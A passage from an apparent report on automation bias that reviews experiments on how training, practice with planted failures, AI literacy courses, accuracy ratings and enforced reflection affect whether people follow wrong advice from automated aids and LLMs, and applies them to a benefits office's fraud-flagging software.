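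Everyone then worked with the aid for another 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when there was no alarm, the practice group looked up information about 19 times a minute and the warned group about 14 times. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18.2% of the practice group failed to notice before the situation became critical, compared with 80% of the warned group, who had been told that the aid could miss a fault.

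At the second miss, the practice group's rate was again 18.2%, while the warned group's had fallen to 22.2%. The warned students had learned about as much from one miss on the job as the others had from training. Practice is therefore less useful where the first miss is harmless and operators find out about it quickly, as these students presumably did when the cabin readings went out of range. A radiologist may learn of a missed tumour a year later, after the patient has been harmed, or never learn of it.

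The false diagnosis at the end misled both groups about equally, and 74% of the students sent the wrong repair order. By then the warned students had already worked through two missed alarms and the practice group four, but neither group had become more careful about diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, students in both groups had looked at about 60% of the information relevant to verifying each diagnosis. Those who later detected the false diagnosis had looked at 89%, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

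In a companion study in 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper planted false diagnoses in the training instead. As Bahner and colleagues summarise it, students who had met these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that the aid might fail. But they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. This second result is less secure than the first because it came from an exploratory analysis.

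People seem to learn which function of an aid fails and keep trusting the others. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, since a faulty alarm need not mean a faulty diagnosis. They advise trainers to plant failures of every function. This is reasonable, but each experiment planted only one kind of failure, so neither shows that students who practise with both will improve at both. Bahner and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to another, so trainers should watch for this.

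Skitka's explanations made students follow fewer wrong directives but did not help them notice unannounced events. Practice with missed alarms improved noticing, but not resistance to wrong directives. The two simulations differ too much to support a general rule. Still, a course can easily include both methods, and an employer worried about missed problems has little reason to rely on explanation alone.

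The samples were also very small. One student did not follow the instructions, which left 23, and judging by the percentages, the researchers compared eight of ten warned students with two of eleven who had practised. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The finding that practice with missed alarms did not help with false diagnoses is weaker, because an experiment this small cannot distinguish no effect from a moderate one.

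### One false diagnosis at the start

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported a larger test with a newer version of the same simulation. They trained 88 engineering students over two sessions and then divided them into four groups of 22 for the main session. For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault, then diagnosed five or twenty faults correctly before giving a false diagnosis at the end. For the other half, the false diagnosis at the end was the first they had seen.

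Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not experienced an early failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The result for early failure is only just statistically significant. By the same test, it would not have been significant if three students in the group with an early failure had followed the final diagnosis instead of two.

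Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early false diagnosis and recovered only after about twenty correct ones. But students did not check less as their trust returned. Among those who worked through twenty correct diagnoses, students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. The students who had experienced the failure did not take significantly longer to verify the aid.

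But looking at the readings was not always enough. As soon as students accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings they had looked at and what these had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not looked at everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not recall correctly what they saw. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

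Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, they found that 11 of the 18 who followed a false diagnosis had looked at all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer on a reading when it did not fit the diagnosis, whereas those who followed the aid did not slow down. A supervisor who counted clicks would have judged many of them diligent. Their error does not fit neatly into the distinction between weak and strong automation bias, because they consulted the evidence but did not take it in. A training routine that only requires operators to open a second source could produce more errors of this kind.

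The Berlin results vary a good deal between similar experiments. Manzey and colleagues note that 21% of participants followed a false diagnosis in one of their group's earlier experiments and about 75% in another. An employer should therefore rely on the direction of the effects but not their size. The researchers also point out that automation bias develops over months and years in real jobs, while their experiments compressed it into a few hours. Students met the early failure and the final one in the same session, so the experiments did not test whether the benefit would last a month.

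None of these experiments used a modern AI system. The aid in Berlin had an alarm and a diagnosis, and trainers could plant a failure in each. A language model that summarises files, answers questions and drafts letters is harder to divide up. Practising with a faulty summary may or may not make someone more careful about a drafted letter.

### What Patriot and Aegis crews rehearsed

Military crews practise far more than these students did, but practice can also teach people to follow a system without question. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defence systems with similar capabilities, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify them automatically. Crews can decide for themselves whether to fire, or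 select a mode in which the system fires unless someone stops it.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to decide how to respond to an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's air-defence training emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot had also performed well in the Gulf War a decade earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, the guidance, the drills and this past success together taught operators to react quickly and trust the system.

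In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the automatic firing mode was off, and an operator who had the power to stop the attack made a commission error by confirming it on a target that the system had misidentified. Training was only one of the causes. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the displays, software and protocols for using the system.

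A drill in which the display is always right resembles the training of the warned group in Berlin. Those students heard that the aid could fail, but it was right about every fault they practised on. Operators who repeat the same routine with a system that never errs get faster, but they don't learn when to stop relying on it.

The Navy has preferred to leave decisions to people. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify a radar contact, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. This equipment sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. If no answer comes, the manual advises crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. This is good teaching by the standards of the benefits office's course, because it names a likely failure and an independent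 source of evidence. But the manual also tells crews to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct answer does not arrive, a default that could undo the rest of the advice under pressure.

Crews can also make mistakes when the system is correct. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

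Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of harm from bias against automation, but it is weak evidence that sceptical training causes such errors. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information, which sounds more like the inattentive students in Berlin than like operators who distrusted their equipment. The two systems also had different crews and faced different threats in different wars, so the comparison is not controlled. The case shows that operators need practice with correct output that contradicts what they expect, preferably under time pressure. If every surprise in a course is the system's mistake, trainees may learn to trust their first impression over the system.

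### Building a practice set

The benefits office could assemble its practice set from closed claims where it has since established the facts. If each folder already contains the payslips and phone call notes, a claim might take 20 minutes instead of an hour, and a set of 24 claims would take eight hours.

| Claims in the practice set | Number | What the caseworker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly, with a large sum at stake | 4 | Uphold the flag |
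| Flagged correctly, but with suspension recommended over a trivial sum | 1 | Accept the finding and reject the suspension |
| Flagged because of a namesake's tax record | 3 | Clear the flag |
| Flagged because the software averaged a seasonal worker's earnings | 4 | Clear the flag |
| Flagged because of an outdated employer record | 3 | Clear the flag |
| Not flagged, and honest | 7 | Leave the payment alone |
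| Not flagged, but misreporting income from cash work | 2 | Refer the claim to an investigator |

The choice of failures follows the Berlin finding that people do not necessarily apply a lesson about one function to another. Practising only with wrong flags would probably do little to improve how caseworkers review unflagged claims. Each folder also needs evidence that would expose the error, such as a dated payslip. Without it, caseworkers will learn only what they have already heard, that the software is sometimes wrong, and not how to find out when. Using the software's real past mistakes avoids invented errors that are too obvious. At least one of the correct flags should look wrong at first, perhaps because the claimant's file is tidy and her explanation sounds plausible.

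Research has not established how many failures to plant. In one experiment, participants changed their behaviour after the system gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and in another they did so after a single false diagnosis. Neither experiment compared different numbers of failures. It seems sensible to include each important kind of failure a few times rather than many failures of one kind.

The proportion of failures matters too, because trainees will take it as a guide to the real system. In the table, a third of the flags are correct, as in the office's real queue. Among the office's unflagged claims, only one in 191 involves misreporting. At an hour each, caseworkers would spend about 190 hours on these claims before they could expect to find one. In the practice set, the rate is therefore two in nine, and the trainer has to tell caseworkers that this is far higher than they will meet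 at work.

If the trainer leaves that out, the set could make the software look much worse than it is. People often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, as Skitka's students did. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which describes this tendency, also cites earlier work suggesting that an aid may be worse than none once its reliability falls below about 70–75%. If a good system fails in a third of the practice cases, operators could reasonably conclude that they should ignore it.

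Caseworkers also need to know that the benefits software classifies 96.5% of all claims correctly but is wrong about two-thirds of the claims it flags. The first figure includes the 19,000 honest claimants it doesn't flag, whose files caseworkers rarely see. Someone who knows only the second figure may think the software is useless, although it narrows 20,000 claims to 900 and catches three-quarters of the misreporting.

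Telling operators about a system's errors does not have to lower their trust in it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment in which people looked for underwater mines using an automated detector. Those who knew the detector's false alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not. Their tendency to report a mine also stayed about the same whether the rate was low or high, while the uninformed participants' tendency changed with the rate. Steadier responses are not necessarily better, but the result offers some reassurance to trainers who hesitate to share the real error rates.

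The office should warn caseworkers in advance that some claims in the set contain errors, without revealing which ones. It could then go through the answers after every eight claims. Bahner and colleagues gave feedback after each 20-minute unit, and their students became more watchful. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance with an aid whose reliability changed over time. Their trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. Correcting people after every case may therefore make them more wary in general without making them better at judging when to be wary. This is a tentative reason to wait until the end of a block, because neither experiment compared the two timings.

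Before giving the answers, the trainer could put the folders away and ask what a particular payslip showed. The Berlin researchers asked such questions only to find out why students had made mistakes, so it is unknown whether the questions work as a teaching method. The trainer would at least learn which caseworkers had opened the right document without taking it in. Caseworkers could also write down the income on the payslip, and whether it fits the software's figure, before deciding on a claim.

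Scoring caseworkers only on how many claims they judge correctly can encourage blanket distrust. A caseworker who cleared all fifteen flags without reading a single file would be correct on ten of them. With an aid that is right 94% of the time, the same scoring would reward someone who accepted everything. The trainer should therefore count separately how many wrong flags each caseworker cleared and how many correct flags each upheld, and do the same for unflagged claims. These counts are especially important because neither the Berlin experiment with missed alarms nor the one with 88 students measured how often participants rejected correct diagnoses. Their results therefore cannot rule out that practice with failures increases under-reliance.

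Training all six caseworkers would take 48 hours, enough time to check 48 real claims. Under the office's ten-day default, the software would suspend payment on all 48, and about 32 of those claimants would be honest. The office would have to switch off the default during the training or bring in other staff.

The practice set will also go out of date, because when the vendor updates the software, some of the old errors may disappear and new ones may appear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations and governments may need to make operators requalify as a system changes. For the benefits office, this would mean collecting wrong flags from the new version and rebuilding the set before the caseworkers practise again.

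## What courses in AI literacy change and what they leave unchanged

A general course in AI needs less upkeep than a practice set, which fits only one version of one system, and an employer can point to the course as a step taken under Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. Such courses aim to teach AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skills people need to understand AI systems, use them and judge their output. Courses can raise scores on some measures of AI literacy, but few experiments have directly tested whether people who take them then accept fewer wrong recommendations or reject fewer correct ones.

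### What a general course teaches

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment with a course in which people play the part of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The paper's literacy scale gives a fair idea of what such courses cover. The ten items include handling data, programming, ethics, applying AI, and AI's basic concepts, advantages and disadvantages. Two more concern recognising persuasion by AI and the influence it has.

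People who took the training scored 55.22 in total, against 51.44 for a control group. The totals don't show how uneven the difference was. About two-thirds of it came from three items: data, programming and concepts. On both persuasion items the groups were nearly level, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. These items are the closest to an operator's problem of noticing when they are being persuaded by a confident recommendation.

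Results also depend on which test the trainer uses. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed two cohorts through training for AI users that was part of a robotics programme. The first cohort had 13 trainees, five from the US Navy and eight from community colleges. Across both cohorts, trainees improved significantly on quizzes after each unit, but not on either of two broader tests of AI literacy. With cohorts this small, a moderate gain on the broader tests could have gone undetected.

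Even thorough knowledge of a system's limits may not help with a particular case. Suppose a doctor has learned that a diagnostic aid is right for 90 patients in 100. She knows to expect about ten wrong diagnoses in the next hundred, but not which ones they will be. If she accepts them all, she makes about ten errors. If she doubts ten picked at random, she will on average doubt one wrong diagnosis and nine correct ones. To do better, she needs to assess evidence about the particular patient and judge whether she or the aid is more likely to be right. People find both hard, especially in difficult cases, where the aid would be most useful.

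A course can still help indirectly by persuading her to look for that evidence, but she then has to look for it herself in case after case, weeks after the course has ended.

### The Lahore trials

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run from June to August 2025 by a team led by researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken an unusually long course, with 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The training in critical evaluation ought to protect them from automation bias.

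Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 randomly chosen doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other 22. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, these errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

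*Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial plan registered in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, sets out the scoring. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. A bad recommendation could therefore lower a doctor's marks for reasoning as well as for the final diagnosis.

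Doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On choosing the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the overall score on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

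Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors safe from bad output. How much the training helped is unknown, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost more than 14 points, fewer, or the same number. To measure the effect of the course, the researchers would have had to withhold it from some doctors at random and give them the same flawed recommendations. The trial therefore shows neither that AI courses are useless nor that the losses would have been worse without one.

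The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, which makes the 14 points harder to interpret. Doctors shown planted errors received bad advice on three cases and also missed the good advice the other group received. A doctor who spotted every error, rejected the advice and worked alone would probably still have scored lower than a colleague who was shown a correct answer.

An earlier trial by the Lahore researchers suggests how large that second effect could be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors worked through up to six cases, and half of them, chosen at random, had access to an LLM. Those with access averaged 71.4% and those with only conventional resources 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The estimated loss on the flawed cases in the later trial was almost the same, at 28 points. Doctors who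 received planted errors may therefore have done about as well on those cases as they would have without an LLM. The comparison is loose, because doctors with sound advice scored much higher in the later trial, so the doctors, cases or software must have differed. Still, it leaves unclear how much of the loss came from doctors adopting wrong advice and how much from lacking good advice.

Doctors in the earlier trial may also have made the opposite error. The LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it. They may have rejected good suggestions, not asked for them, or left out details that the LLM would have written down and the markers would have rewarded. A course that made these doctors more suspicious of LLM output in general might have lowered their scores further. The abstract's conclusion that the result underlines "the critical need for AI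 education" does not follow, because this trial had no untrained doctors either and so measured the benefit of having the LLM rather than the benefit of training.

### Ratings that vary from case to case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the same team added accuracy ratings to the screen. All 72 doctors again had AI training. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups of doctors received three recommendations with planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurately ChatGPT performs on a benchmark, and saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light with each recommendation. The ratings were averages of assessments by three LLMs from different families.

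Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be quite small. Because these doctors received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, the trial does not separate their effects. The ratings seem more likely to be the cause, since a 20-hour course already supplies general facts like the benchmark figure. Doctors can use a rating for each case to decide where to focus their effort. Skitka's "Verify" prompt could not guide people in this way because it was the same beside every directive.

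Such ratings would probably help less in a hospital than they did in the trial. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a disease is rare or the published evidence is misleading, rating models trained on similar text may well repeat it and show a green light. Doctors who had learned to rely on the traffic light would then see two systems agree and have less reason to check. The overall score also doesn't show whether the ratings ever discouraged doctors from following a correct recommendation.

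All 72 doctors in the trial had already had the training, and a change to the display made a measurable difference among them. This does not show that training is redundant, because the ratings might work worse, or better, on people who have not had it. But the result is easier to act on than anything the other two trials show about the course itself.

### West Point cadets and the public

The most encouraging comparison of people with and without AI education comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. West Point teaches every cadet the fundamentals of AI and how to work with it, as well as military decision-making.

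Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI system or a human analyst, and it was correct or incorrect at random. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

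Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Taken at face value, these results suggest that whatever protected the cadets from over-reliance did not reduce their under-reliance.

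The second pair of figures seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes them as rounds in which the AI contradicted it. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 702 people would produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and 236 cadets would produce about 524. The paper analyses 1,592 and 516, and contradictions alone should have given much smaller totals. If agreements are included, someone who chose correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figures on wrong advice are less affected, because participants count as misled only if they switch.

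Even so, AI education is a doubtful explanation for the cadets' advantage. West Point selects its students, and these cadets were better at the task before they received any advice. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so their own judgment gave them better grounds for resisting wrong advice. They were also all at an American academy, mostly men, and more likely to be studying science or engineering. They took the survey in May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the public took it in 2022. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited took part, and those who did received a little course credit.

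The adjusted estimates allow for some of these differences, including practice scores and AI background (an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience). Once the analysis separated cadets from the public, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which makes it harder to credit the AI teaching for the difference between the groups. Cadets might have learned something useful that the index does not measure, or the difference might come from military training, motivation or selection. The paper acknowledges that it cannot prove training was the cause.

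In one result, cadets did behave as a good course might teach, by taking account of how thoroughly a system had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). This habit could not help anyone in the experiment, because the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, but it often would at work.

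### A little knowledge

The public's answers came from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), that gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the same task. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's knowledge of AI increased. They predicted that complete novices would distrust AI, people who knew a little would overrate both the AI and their own understanding, and people who knew a lot would recognise its limits.

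The results have roughly that shape. People with the least AI background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The estimate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity, a measure of whether people had heard or read about AI, where the estimate went from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%.

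Horowitz and Kahn surveyed each person once and did not teach them anything, so the curve does not show how a person changes as they learn about AI. People who know a lot about AI probably differ from novices in schooling, occupation and much else, and statistical controls capture only part of that. If the curve did describe individual learners, short courses would be a worry, because an hour's introduction might teach a wary novice just enough to become over-confident in the system.

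The estimate for the most knowledgeable people also depends heavily on the fitted curve, because only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The AI was right about half the time, so some of those who switched answers corrected a mistake and others made one. A fall in switching from 25% to 16% could therefore mean less over-reliance, more under-reliance or some of each.

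On the same index, with slightly different weights, the cadets averaged 0.41 and the comparison group 0.25. The West Point researchers think the cadets were further along the curve, past the point of greatest over-reliance. This explanation fits the averages, but it is based on two surveys in which nobody was assigned to learn about AI, and in the cadet study AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

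### Looking for an untrained comparison group

To measure a course's effect, researchers need to randomly assign people to take it or not, then give everyone both right and wrong advice. Few experiments do this, and those that come close mostly test short tutorials for the public.

Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how literacy training affects reliance in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites their work for the view that AI literacy is among the factors that shape people's trust in AI and reliance on it, alongside first impressions, perceived risk and feedback on performance. A change in reliance is not necessarily an improvement, though, since a tutorial could simply make people reject more advice, both good and bad.

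*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) reports another set of experiments, which used tutorials built from a machine-learning model to teach people to tell deceptive writing from genuine writing. Online workers said the training was useful, but they could not see why particular words counted as signs of deception. They had learned the model's cues but no reason they could apply or dispute in a new case. In one experiment, neither guidelines nor a statement of the model's accuracy significantly increased people's trust in it. Participants trusted its correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

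Skitka's briefing on automation bias is still the closest thing to a controlled test of explanation, and it partly worked. But it covered a single aid, and students flew immediately afterwards, whereas a general course is broader and usually further removed from the work.

Medical schools have begun to pair lectures on AI with cases. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then a case to diagnose with an AI chatbot. Students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using it. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and those who had started badly gained the most. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the chatbot as more influential than the others did. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently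 not whether the change was for the better. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so the lecture may have prevented some bad changes, but it did not prevent all of them. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion, which seems right, because students who abandon a correct diagnosis after using the chatbot will not learn of their mistake from it.

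Some evidence suggests that knowing about AI can make people overestimate how well they are doing. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study from Aalto University in Finland in which people at all skill levels overestimated their performance when they used ChatGPT, and the AI-literate overestimated theirs most. This is another comparison between existing groups, so it does not show that courses cause over-confidence, but it is a reason not to judge a course by asking its graduates whether they now use AI critically. An illusion of competence can itself "hinder appropriate reliance" on AI, according to the title of *Knowing About Knowing*.

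The table sets out the main comparisons of people's answers. In none of them did researchers decide at random who would receive AI training.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore trial, 2025 | 44 trained doctors | Unaltered advice and advice with planted errors | Scores 14.0 points lower with planted errors, partly from losing good advice | Not a planned outcome |
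| Earlier Lahore trial | 58 trained doctors | Access to an LLM and no access | Not a planned outcome | Doctors with access scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone, for unclear reasons |
| Qazi and colleagues | 72 trained doctors | Advice with and without accuracy ratings | Scores 7.6 points higher with ratings, over sound and flawed cases together | Not separable from the overall score |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Two existing groups | Followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds, against 9.0% | Rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, against 45.1%, but the count is doubtful |
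| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | People with different AI backgrounds | Switching rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 16%, after right and wrong advice together | Not separable from the switching rate |
| Hayden and colleagues | 185 medical students | Answers before and after using a chatbot | 26 students became less accurate | Not separable from the 94 whose accuracy did not change |

### Knowing the work

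Knowledge of the job has helped people resist wrong output somewhat more than knowledge of AI has. In the 2023 study by Dratsch and others, radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Their extra skill made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong and they had to rely on what they could see in the image, and they still misread more than half of those mammograms.

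*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for tutors when it compared their decisions about tutoring with those of participants from an online research panel. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without any explanation, tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Without AI suggestions the two groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors do not seem to have been simply better at the questions. Their advantage was also not significant when the AI explained its suggestion only in words. Perhaps experts find a wrong answer harder to dismiss when it comes with a plausible argument, but a nonsignificant difference in one condition is weak evidence for that.

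Neither experience nor AI background is randomly assigned, and radiologists who stay in the profession for decades may differ from those who leave. But there is a plausible mechanism for an effect of experience, because knowing what a tumour looks like gives radiologists evidence about the image in front of them, while knowing how neural networks learn does not.

For the benefits office, this suggests teaching less about AI and more about payslips. Caseworkers do need some general knowledge, such as that a chatbot's fluent text isn't necessarily accurate, but an hour or two might cover it. A course as long as the one in Lahore would take the six caseworkers 120 hours in total, two and a half times as long as the practice set. Before committing that much time, the office could send three caseworkers, chosen at random, on the course and then have all six review the same set of right and wrong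 flags. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a city with several such offices could pool their results to get a comparison that the Lahore trials lack.

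## Giving operators time to reflect, and teaching them to use it

Knowing how to read a payslip only helps caseworkers who stop to read it before they accept a flag. Employers can give staff "time to reflect" in three ways. They can allow more minutes for each case, make operators judge the case before they see the system's output, or give them questions that prompt them to look for evidence against that output. These measures work differently, and researchers have rarely tested them separately.

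### Minutes, order and questions

The usual argument for all three comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people make most judgments quickly, by rules of thumb, and rarely switch to slower analysis because it takes effort. Extra time makes that analysis possible but does not prompt it, so a caseworker who decides within twenty seconds that a flag is right could spend the rest of the hour writing up her reasons instead of checking the flag.

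Judging a case before seeing the system's output should counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion a person sees. If a caseworker writes down a claimant's income before she sees the software's figure, she can compare the two, and a difference gives her a reason to look again. But she has to judge every case unaided, including those where the software is right, and the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that she and the software both make.

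A caseworker who looks for support for a fraud flag can often find it, because even an honest claimant's file may well contain something that fits the accusation. Asking what the file would contain if the flag were wrong directs her to a particular document, such as a tax record with somebody else's date of birth. This question helps only if she knows the work well enough to answer it and the evidence exists.

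### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, procedures that interrupt quick judgment at the moment of decision and make people think before they accept advice. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The researchers chose an easier subject than medicine and analysed answers from 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the questions and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

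Two of the designs showed participants the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other three were forms of cognitive forcing, in which participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group answered without any AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI picked correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

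Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, so the gain on wrong suggestions probably came with a loss on right ones. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. By this rough estimate, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. The flags in the benefits office are wrong two times in three, so its caseworkers could gain a lot. A hospital whose software misreads one scan in fifty might lose some accuracy overall, but that could still be acceptable if the errors forcing prevented were the most serious ones.

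It is unclear which design was responsible. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs when comparing them with the plain explanations, and found no significant differences among the three. The 30-second wait may have helped as much as answering first, or not at all.

Forcing also took more time and reduced participants' goodwill. The wait added six and a half minutes to a block of 13 questions. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who trusted and liked a design less tended to do better when its suggestions were wrong.

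The researchers also split participants in half by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more. The share rose from 3% to 6% among the others, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already do well, and they worry that it could widen the gap. That conclusion depends on the measure, because both halves improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

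People who enjoy thinking also liked the forcing designs less than the plain explanations, while the others rated the two about the same. Complaints from staff are therefore a poor guide to whether such a procedure helps them.

### A slow algorithm

Delay looks more promising in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). They suggest that software should perhaps respond more slowly when it advises on an important decision, such as parole. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes online and in-person experiments in which separate groups of people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm took longer to respond, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". In interviews, participants often said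 they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

That is better than general distrust, which would have made people follow the good algorithms less too. But it does not show that extra time alone helps, because the delay came before the advice, when participants could form their own view. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment also came before the advice. In *Decision Time*, Susser distinguishes how long an automated judgment takes from its timing, the point at which a system intervenes. A slow algorithm changes both. Employers who only reduce the number of cases give people extra time after the advice has appeared, which is a different measure.

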